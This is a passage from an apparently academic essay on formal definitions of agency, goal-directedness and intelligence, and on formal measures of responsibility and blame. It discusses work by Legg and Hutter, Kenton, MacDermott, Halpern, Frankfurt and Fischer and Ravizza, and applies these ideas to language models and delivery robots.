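$E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, in bits. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10.

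The sum has a term for each of infinitely many environments, and any real agent meets almost none of them. Nearly every term therefore depends on how much reward the agent would get if someone put it in an environment it never meets. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score despite beating the world champion, because it could only play chess. A simple program that tracks which actions have brought reward scores higher, because it would do at least a little better than chance in many environments.

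Legg and Hutter use a game to explain why success on one occasion isn't enough to show intelligence. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player says yes every time. But this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth, and a player too dim to notice the pattern may say no and survive. Although the dim player does better in this game, their measure of intelligence should rate the sensible player higher overall, because the same game without the gun has a shorter description and therefore more weight.

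Nobody can compute the score, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment, and any practical test can use only a finite sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the measure's major downside. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe environments, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unfavourable choice can give even a very capable agent a low score.

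The definition places no limits on an agent's internal workings, so two systems with the same policy get the same score. A table listing an intelligent agent's response to every possible history would score as highly as the agent. Block would reject that result, but Legg and Hutter can accept it because they treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, whatever those capacities are.

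### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a test for agency that needs far fewer conditionals. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

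$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it tries right | Success if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
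| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants the cheese will switch to the left in the second and third rows and return to the right in the fourth, provided it knows about the change, for example from repeated trials under the new conditions. If the experimenter moves the cheese once without warning and the mouse goes right as usual, that isn't evidence against its being an agent.

If the turnings at Ana's gate were swapped, her choice would similarly show whether she wants speed or is following a habit. Kenton and colleagues in effect use that difference as their criterion for agency.

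Further changes can show the mouse's goal. Suppose the experimenter makes sure the mouse gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which suggests that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such comparisons into a procedure for structural causal models, and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which few real agents do. Another is that separate agents have different goals. If a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

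The same reasoning applies to what a system is trying to influence. Engineers might train a recommender system to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users, hoping to remove any incentive to change the users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the engineers may have fitted that model to past users' clicks. If so, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the policy the system learns. On this account, the system is still influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

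Kenton and colleagues contrast agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as effectively as any agent could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

### Judging from the record alone

A different test compares two kinds of explanation for what a system did. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) start with even odds that the system is an agent or a device. A device explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best step towards it. They then use Bayes' rule to find which kind better predicts the observed behaviour.

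They tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. The odds still favoured an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although it needed only 36, because simple reactions would rarely have taken it there. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

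Kenton and colleagues describe this as a test of whether a goal compresses the behaviour, since an explanation that makes a record probable also allows a short description of it. They object that the test can't work when there is almost nothing to compress, as with the mouse's single choice between left and right. They also object that it uses only what the system actually does, so it may count a rock that behaves perfectly by accident as an agent.

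A clockwork mouse that always goes right illustrates this second objection better than the rock, which is an easy case because "it stays where it is" is already shorter than any description that mentions a goal. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about a falling stone. If the cheese has always been on the right, the clockwork mouse and a real one leave the same record, so the record can't show which of them would follow the cheese to the left. Orseau and colleagues' method could tell them apart given records from days when the cheese was elsewhere, but somebody has to arrange those days. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids.

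### Thermostats and frozen policies

Kenton and colleagues test for agency by asking whether a system would adapt, so they don't count a thermostat as an agent. In Levine's example, it doesn't adapt when someone swaps its heater for an air conditioner. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. For most programs trained by reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as an agent but not the finished program, because a program with a frozen policy would behave differently only if someone retrained it in the new conditions.

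Some animal behaviour raises the same problem. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this leads them to the sea, but street lamps can lead them inland. A hatchling that keeps crawling towards the lamps fails the test, although natural selection might eventually produce turtles that ignore them.

Kenton and colleagues see this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Block said something similar about his machine and its programmers. But the result is of little use to someone who shares a building with a trained robot. A robot that competently pursues a harmful goal in every situation it meets is dangerous even if it would fail to adapt to reversed controls.

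The verdict can also depend on how an analyst describes the system. If someone lengthens the left road at Ana's gate and tells the delivery robot, it turns right. If the analyst treats the road lengths as inputs, the robot's policy hasn't changed, because it still takes the shorter road. If the analyst treats them as facts about how the world works, the policy has changed from left to right. A language model with fixed weights is ambiguous in the same way, because someone can tell it in the prompt that the controls are reversed. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in general terms in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They show that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in one description of a mouse and none in another, although the two are essentially the same model.

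### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a score. Following Dennett, they measure how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. They take a candidate utility function, use it with the Boltzmann rule to predict what the system will do, and choose the rationality parameter $\beta$ that makes the predictions most accurate. The score is how much better these predictions are than random guessing. For a single decision among $n$ acts it is

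$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where the average is over the situations that arise and what the system does in them.

Suppose cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, and a mouse that can see it goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best $\beta$ is then $\log 2$, which predicts the right direction with probability 0.8. The average log probability it gives the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two acts, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. If the mouse's choice can't affect whether it gets the cheese, its score for that goal is also 0.

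A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They add that anyone who prefers to call it negative goal-directedness can change the sign.

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a set of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The set has to be limited, because if utility could depend on the acts themselves, every deterministic system would get the maximum score, for the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner fits any policy. They avoid this by considering only goals about certain outcomes, such as where the cheese ends up, so the score depends on which outcomes the analyst thinks to include.

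Success at an easy task is also weak evidence of an aim. In a simulated world with a cliff, the score for an optimal agent fell from 37.8 with one goal square to between 16.8 and 21.4 with two, three or four, because more goal squares let more policies succeed. When the researchers searched for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted it well.

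The measure still depends on the situations in the record. The clockwork mouse scores 0.69, as high as any real mouse, if the cheese is always on the right, but 0 if the cheese is on each side equally often. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score may not carry over to new conditions, and suggest that measuring it while an experimenter changes the environment might help.

### A language model in a maze

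In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. They gave it a complete text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids had five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze. There were ten grids for each of the 30 combinations, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

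The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in mazes. The researchers then rotated, mirrored or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

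Arghal and colleagues also varied whether a key was useful. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without the key. They suspect that the model had learned in training that keys usually matter in games.

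Removing the door is close to the kind of change that Kenton and colleagues ask for, because it alters what picking up the key achieves. The model mostly adapted. Reversing the moves, so that "left" took the model right, would more closely match the ice in the mouse's case.

A model that fails may still have been aiming at the goal, but with a mistaken picture of the grid. To check, the researchers trained probes to read a map from the model's internal activity. The best type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe read. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

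The 57.9% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. On open floor, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so even a random move would often look right on a mistaken map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one. Changing the internal activity at a single layer did not change the model's moves, and only changes across all layers at once had an effect. It remains unclear whether the model uses the map that the probes found to choose its moves.

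### Machinery that never runs

What a system would do in other conditions usually depends on parts that are idle in the actual conditions. Some philosophers object that idle parts can't make a difference to a mind. Tim Maudlin developed this objection in 1989 against the view that being conscious consists of running the right program.

1. Take a machine that is running the program on some input, and record every state it passes through.
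2. Build a second machine that passes through the same states in order, as a music box plays its tune. It would do the same whatever the input, so it isn't running the program.
3. Attach copies of the original machine to it, set up to take over if the input is different. The whole assembly would now respond correctly to any input, so it does count as running the program.
4. Give it the recorded input. The copies never move.

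If running the program is what makes a system conscious, the copies have made the assembly conscious without doing anything. Maudlin found this absurd because he thought a system's experience during a period depends on its physical activity in that period.

Mark Bishop argued in the other direction in 2002. He imagined a robot that is supposedly conscious because of its program, and whose inputs are known in advance. An engineer deletes, one at a time, the branches of the program that those inputs will never trigger. The robot's activity doesn't change, but its program ends up as a fixed list of steps. Either this list is enough for consciousness, or the robot lost its experience because the engineer deleted branches it would never have run.

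David Chalmers explained the problem with saying that only a system's actual sequence of states determines which program it runs. If the system needn't be able to respond correctly to other inputs, almost anything that passes through enough different states, even a rock, could count as running any program.

The objection is much weaker against definitions of agency and intelligence. A lifeguard can save a drowning swimmer even on a day when nobody needs saving, and it isn't odd that this ability depends on skills she isn't using. Similarly, Maudlin's copies give his assembly an ability it lacked before. Consciousness is a harder case because an experience seems to be an event at a particular time rather than an ability. Someone could agree with Maudlin about experience and still define an agent as a system that would adapt.

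Defenders of the programming view can reply by drawing on the theory of dispositions. A glass packed in foam wouldn't break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say the foam masks the disposition without removing it. So a system can keep a disposition even when the matching conditional is false. Suppose someone wedges the unused parts of Maudlin's original machine so that they can't move. The machine would no longer respond correctly to other inputs, but on this view the wedge only masks its ability to do so. The defender can therefore deny that the wedge would switch off the machine's experience.

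This helps less against Bishop, whose engineer removes the unused branches instead of blocking them. Colin Klein argued in 2008 that the dispositions that matter belong to the active parts, so the unused structure isn't needed. A defender who uses this argument must still explain why the active parts of a music box don't have the right dispositions too.

Masks can also mislead someone testing for agency. Suppose the mouse wears a harness that would drag it to the right if it tried to go left. The cheese is on the right, the mouse goes there by itself, and the harness stays slack. If an experimenter moved the cheese to the left, the mouse would still end up on the right. He might conclude that it was no more an agent than the rock, unless he took off the harness or noticed the mouse pulling against it. Harry Frankfurt's cases about responsibility use a similar device, which would control what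 a person does but never has to act.

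## Responsibility and what the agent could have done

People who blame someone for a harm usually make two assumptions that no record of events can confirm. The first is a conditional about outcomes, that the harm would not have happened if the person had acted differently. The second depends on conditionals about behaviour, and is that the person could have acted differently, or would have done so given a good enough reason. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug and the patient dies. The first assumption is false if an untreatable illness would have killed the patient that day anyway, and the second is in doubt if a gunman forced the doctor to give the drug.

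### When several causes are each enough

Lawyers check the first assumption with the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. The test fails when several causes are each enough to produce the harm. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the example of an election between Mr B and Mr G with eleven voters. If Mr B wins 6–5, each vote for him passes the test, because switching it would have made Mr G the winner. If he wins 11–0, switching any single vote would not have changed the result, so the test implies that nobody who voted for him caused him to win.

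Chockler and Halpern let the observer change other facts first. A vote counts as a cause if the result would have depended on it after some change in the other votes. Its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of changes needed. After a 6–5 win, $k$ is 0 and each supporter scores 1. After an 11–0 win, five other people have to switch before one vote decides the result, so each supporter scores 1/6. After a win by 1,001 to 0, each scores 1/501. The scores aren't shares of a fixed total, since the six winning voters in the close election have 6 between them.

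Letting the observer change other facts could make almost anything a cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the breakage would have depended on Billy's throw, although his rock never in fact touched the bottle. Chockler and Halpern exclude him with a further condition. Billy's throw must still be enough to break the bottle when the observer restores any of the actual facts that link his throw to the breakage. If the observer restores the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, while Suzy still doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so Billy scores 0. Suzy scores 1/2, because one change (Billy not throwing) makes her throw decisive. The model must include whose rock hit the bottle, because if it included only the two throws and the breakage, both throws would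 count as causes.

Legal theory addresses the same problem with Richard Wright's NESS test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with the definition based on structural causal models. Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Any six of the eleven votes were sufficient for Mr B to win, and each vote is necessary to any set of six that includes it, so every vote counts as a cause.

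Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But the measure does not account for what the agent knew. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected before acting, which is 1/10 for every marksman.

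### Beliefs, costs and intentions

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the other options the agent had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add both. To find how blameworthy an agent is for a harm $\varphi$, they compare the act $a$ with each alternative $a'$. Write $P_a(\varphi)$ for the probability, before the agent acts, that $a$ would lead to the harm. The difference the choice makes is

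$$\delta = \max\left(0,\; P_a(\varphi) - P_{a'}(\varphi)\right)$$

and the blameworthiness of $a$ relative to $a'$ is

$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max\left(c(a') - c(a),\, 0\right)}{N}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of each act to the agent, and $N$ is a number larger than every cost. The larger $N$ is, the less an alternative's high cost reduces the agent's blame. The act's overall blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

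Suppose the doctor could have prescribed the drug at once, at no cost to herself, or first run a test that would have removed any risk. She believed the drug would kill 1% of patients like this one. A leaflet she never read gives the figure as 30%. Let $N$ be 10.

| Risk used in the calculation | Cost of the test to the doctor | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as she believed | 2 | 0.008 |
| 30%, as in the leaflet | 2 | 0.24 |
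| 30%, as in the leaflet | 8 | 0.06 |

The test might cost her 8 if it exposed her to a dangerous infection. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point with Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, but few people would blame him much.

Using the leaflet's estimate instead of the doctor's own changes the answer by a factor of thirty, and the formula doesn't determine which to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think an observer should often use the probabilities the agent *should* have had. Otherwise a lazy doctor could escape blame by not reading, and a drunk driver by feeling sure that he was safe. This is reasonable, but someone must then decide how much reading is enough before applying the formula.

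The definition also assigns blame for each outcome separately. Suppose an agent doesn't pull a lever and six people die. Pulling it would have given one of them an 80% chance of survival and made no difference to the other five. Ignoring costs, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.8 for that person's death and 0 for each of the others.

Blame is harder to assign in groups. If every fisherman in a bay has good reason to expect the others to overfish, each can say that his own restraint would hardly have helped, so each gets a low blame score when the stocks collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that these scores may add up to much less than 1. The fishermen score close to 1 when treated as a single agent, because together they could have saved the fish. How to divide that blame among them remains an open problem.

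Whether an agent intended an outcome depends on what it would have done in a different situation. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have performed the act had the act been unable to affect that outcome. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. If he wants only Rufus dead, he would not have planted a bomb that couldn't harm Rufus, but he would still have planted one that couldn't harm Sibella. He therefore intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's.

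If Louis wants both of them dead, and either death would be reason enough, this rough definition fails in the same way as the but-for test. He would have planted the bomb even if it could harm only Rufus or only Sibella, so he seems to have intended neither death. Under the full definition, he intended the smallest set of outcomes that would have removed his reason to plant the bomb if they were going to happen without it. That set contains both deaths. To apply this definition, an observer has to know what Louis wants, and inferring motives involves ambiguity.

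### Whether a determined agent could have done otherwise

In a footnote, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the question of determinism and assume that agents always have choices. Determinism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) defines it, is roughly the claim that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens, including what people choose. Compatibilists think that people could have free will even if determinism were true. Incompatibilists think they couldn't, and their best-known argument is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. Beebee (2003), in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, gives a short version:

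1. If determinism is true, whatever a person does follows from the past and the laws of nature.
2. Nobody can make a truth about the past false.
3. Nobody can make a law of nature false.
4. So nobody can make false anything that follows from the past and the laws.
5. Acting freely requires the ability to do something other than what one does.
6. So if determinism is true, nobody acts freely.

David Lewis replied in 1981 that the third step is ambiguous. Beebee discusses his reply using a bidder at an auction who decides not to raise her hand. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the nearest world where she raises it contains a small breach of our laws just beforehand, as with Ana's right turn. So if she had raised her hand, something would have broken a law, but her hand would not have. Lewis thought people are often able to do things that would require such a breach. Nobody can perform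 an act that would itself break a law or cause a breach, such as throwing a stone faster than light. The third step is true if it means only that nobody can perform such an act. But the argument needs it to mean that nobody can do anything that would require a breach, which Lewis denied.

Beebee objects that the breach has to happen somewhere, and Lewis's theory allows it to be the bidder's decision to raise her hand. In that case, if she was able to decide differently, she was able to perform an act that breaks a law, which Lewis said nobody can do. Lewis had argued that an act that didn't actually happen can't begin until events have already diverged from their actual course. But the same reasoning would require an earlier divergence before every divergence, without end.

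Beebee thinks the trouble comes from treating acts differently from other events. If laws only summarise what happens, we can easily see how the bidder could have raised her hand, and just as easily how her decision could have been the breach of law. If laws constrain what happens, they rule out both.

The objection weakens Lewis's claim about what nobody can do more than it weakens his claim that the bidder could have raised her hand. A compatibilist could keep the second claim and look for a better account of ability. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, a later abstract, Beebee defends Lewis against van Inwagen's charge that acting freely in a deterministic world would require the power to perform miracles. But she argues that Lewis can't rule out such a power without a broadly conditional account of ability.

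On the simplest conditional account, the bidder could have raised her hand if she would have done so had she chosen to. Incompatibilists reply that if determinism is true, she couldn't have chosen to. Lewis's *Outline of "Nihil Obstat"* (2001) sketches a different account, on which a person is able to do something if there is no obstacle to it. An obstacle is something that would stop the person and would still be there if things were slightly different. A locked door is an obstacle, but the exact state of the bidder's neurons presumably isn't if a slight change to it would have let her raise her hand.

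### Frankfurt's standby

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that blame doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Black wants Jones to kill Smith but would rather not get involved. He watches Jones, ready to make him do it if Jones seems about to decide against it. In many versions Black would do this through a device in Jones's brain. Jones decides to kill Smith for reasons of his own and does so, and Black never intervenes. Jones couldn't have avoided killing Smith, yet he seems as much to blame as he would be if Black had not been there.

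If Frankfurt's claim about blame is right, someone could accept the consequence argument, which is about free action, and still hold people responsible for what they do.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply their definition to a version in which Jones poisons Smith. Let $q$ be the probability that Black would have made Jones kill Smith anyway. Smith is certain to die if Jones uses the poison and dies with probability $q$ if he doesn't, so, ignoring costs, Jones's blameworthiness is $1-q$, which is 0 if Black was certain to succeed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result, although their definitions also imply that Jones caused the death and intended it. They add that nobody can really be certain such a back-up would work.

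The result looks less strange if the observer uses Jones's beliefs. If Jones reasonably thinks he is alone, $q$ is 0 and he is fully blameworthy. But the formula assigns almost no blame to a hired killer who knows that a second killer is waiting in case he loses his nerve. Few people would excuse him, because he still chose to kill, even though he made little difference to whether the victim died.

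Robert Kane and David Widerker developed the strongest reply to Frankfurt, which concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. Suppose Jones always blushes shortly before deciding to kill, and Black will step in if he sees no blush. If whatever causes the blush also determines the decision, an incompatibilist won't agree that Jones is to blame. If it doesn't, Jones could have decided not to kill after blushing, so he had an alternative.

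Derk Pereboom designed a case to avoid this dilemma. Joe is thinking of cheating on his taxes. He could decide against it only if he first paid more attention to the moral reasons, which he could do at will. If he did, however, a hidden device would make him cheat. He never pays more attention, and he cheats without the device. Nothing determined his decision, and he couldn't have decided to be honest. Critics reply that he could still have paid more attention, and that this alternative is enough to explain why he is to blame.

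The dilemma shows that the original story shouldn't persuade an incompatibilist, but it matters less to someone who already thinks people can be to blame for actions that were determined. That reader can compare two cases in which Jones's action is determined, one with Black in the next room and one with nobody there. It is hard to see why Black's presence should reduce the blame.

### How the agent would respond to other reasons

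In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offered an explanation of why Black makes no difference. They look at the mechanism that actually produced the act, which for Jones is his ordinary deliberation, and ask how it would respond to other reasons. Suppose Jones had learned that the police were watching Smith's house. If his deliberation, left alone, would have led him to give up the plan, it responds to reasons. Black's device would replace that deliberation with a different mechanism, so the observer imagines the device switched off.

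Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions on the mechanism that produces an action for the agent to be responsible. It must let the agent recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern. There must also be at least one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the agent *acts* on a good reason to do otherwise. They don't require the agent to act on every good reason, because then nobody would be to blame for weakness of will. They argue that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any.

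Alfred Mele objected with the case of a man so afraid of going out that he misses his daughter's wedding, although he would leave the house if it were on fire. He knows that the wedding is a good reason to go out, and he would act on one good reason, the fire, so he seems to meet the conditions. Yet it seems harsh to blame him for staying in. Fischer and Ravizza could say that the fire would trigger a different mechanism, but then they would need a rule for telling mechanisms apart. The observer again faces Goodman's problem of deciding what to keep the same while changing the reasons.

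Some American courts have used a rough version of the idea, asking whether a defendant who claimed to have acted on an irresistible impulse would have committed the crime with a policeman at his elbow. If a shoplifter always puts the goods back when a guard appears, that is good evidence that he would not have stolen with a policeman beside him.

Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the agent's own. It is hers partly because she has come to see herself as a fair target for blame when she acts on it. They added this requirement to exclude someone who responds well to reasons, but only because a neuroscientist secretly installed the mechanism the night before.

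### What people do when they assign responsibility

The psychologists Tobias Gerstenberg, David Lagnado and their colleagues have studied for years whether people reason in these ways when they judge others. In *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, Gerstenberg (2024) argues that people change something in a mental model of the world and simulate what would have followed.

In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg applied the idea to animated figures. A red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue figure can move boxes to clear red's path or block it. One group of participants judged whether blue meant to help or hinder, a second judged how likely red would have been to succeed if blue hadn't been there, and a third judged how responsible blue was for the result. The researchers then tried to predict the third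 group's average ratings from the first two groups' judgements. In the second experiment, the figures also reasoned about each other, so blue could pick up a box as if to help and then leave it in the way.

| Basis for predicting responsibility | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention alone | 0.90 | 0.83 |
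| Counterfactual alone | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Visible features, such as the number of steps | 0.65 | 0.50 |

In the first experiment, responsibility judgements depended mostly on judgements of intention, and adding the counterfactual improved predictions only a little. But the counterfactual clearly mattered in some scenes. When blue deliberately blocked red, participants held blue less responsible if red would have run out of time anyway. In the second experiment, the counterfactual was the better single predictor. The model combining both predictors fitted the average judgements best in both experiments, but in the second it was the best fit for only 14 of the 50 individuals. The averages may therefore combine the judgements of some people who care mostly about intentions and others who care mostly about results.

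In a third experiment, red failed in the second of two rounds. Some participants also saw the first round, in which blue either helped red or blocked it. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated red's responsibility for its own failure at 72.7 on average, compared with 44.0 among participants who saw only the second round. A model based on whether red would have succeeded with the beliefs it should have formed predicted these ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. Participants seem to have held red responsible for not learning what it could have from the first round, like the doctor who didn't read the leaflet.

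Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, studied a situation closer to Frankfurt's, in which someone else could have taken the agent's place. Their model simulates what a replacement would have done. People tended to hold an agent more responsible the more likely it was that the outcome would have been different with a replacement. So people may hold an agent less responsible when a standby would have brought about the same outcome, though Frankfurt thought that a standby shouldn't reduce responsibility.

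These results describe how people judge, and people could be judging badly. The animations also provide little evidence on whether blame requires the ability to do otherwise. Participants imagined blue's absence, and nobody asked them whether blue could have chosen differently. Blue was a program that took whichever move it calculated to be best, apart from the occasional tie. Participants still gave it an average rating of 79.7 out of 100 when it hindered red in the third experiment. They may have treated blue as a character in a story, so this doesn't show that they would blame a program.

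### Blaming a program

Suppose the twenty delivery robots at Ana's gate all take the short road and block an ambulance. Twelve would have been enough. Eight others would have to turn right before any one robot's choice made a difference, so each robot's degree of responsibility is 1/9 by Chockler and Halpern's measure.

That calculation includes cases where some robots turn right and others turn left. All the robots run the same program on the same two lengths, so they could split only through a fault. Chockler and Halpern mention a stricter version of their definition that allows only combinations the modeller regards as reasonable. If the modeller rules out split decisions, no single robot's turn can be shown to matter. But if the shared program had given a different answer, all twenty robots would have taken the long road and the ambulance would have got through. The program's answer therefore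 has a degree of responsibility of 1, much as the fishermen are to blame as a group.

It is harder to say whether the program could have answered "right". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an act as intended only if the agent had at least two possible acts, which is why nobody intends an epileptic seizure. They say that the verdict on someone acting with a gun to his head depends on whether the modeller counts refusing as possible. Similarly, a robot's left turn can be blameworthy if the modeller lists both roads as possible acts, but not if he lists only the act that the program produces, because then there is no alternative to compare it with.

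Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wrote partly with AI agents in mind, and they expect such an agent to use the definition mainly before it acts. Listing both roads makes sense at that stage because the agent is still deciding which to take.

Fischer and Ravizza's test avoids the impossible supposition because it changes only the reasons given to the program. The robots' program takes in only two lengths, so no fact about an ambulance could have changed its output. The program therefore fails the test, and the blame falls on the people who built it. An observer can apply the blameworthiness formula to them, using the risk they should have foreseen and what it would have cost to make the robots give way to ambulances.

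A delivery robot controlled by a language model might count as responsive to reasons. An investigator could run a copy with one sentence added to its instructions, saying that an ambulance needs the short road, and then repeat this with other reasons, which no court can do with a human defendant. If the copy takes the long road whenever the reason is good enough, its mechanism responds to reasons, at least in the situations tested. That wouldn't establish that the robot deserves blame, because Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to see itself as a fair target for blame, and the robot may not. But the test would help the investigator find out what went wrong. If the original robot knew about the ambulance and took the short road anyway, the investigator should look for a fault in how it weighs reasons. If nobody had told it, the investigator should ask who could have done so and how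 much effort that would have taken.
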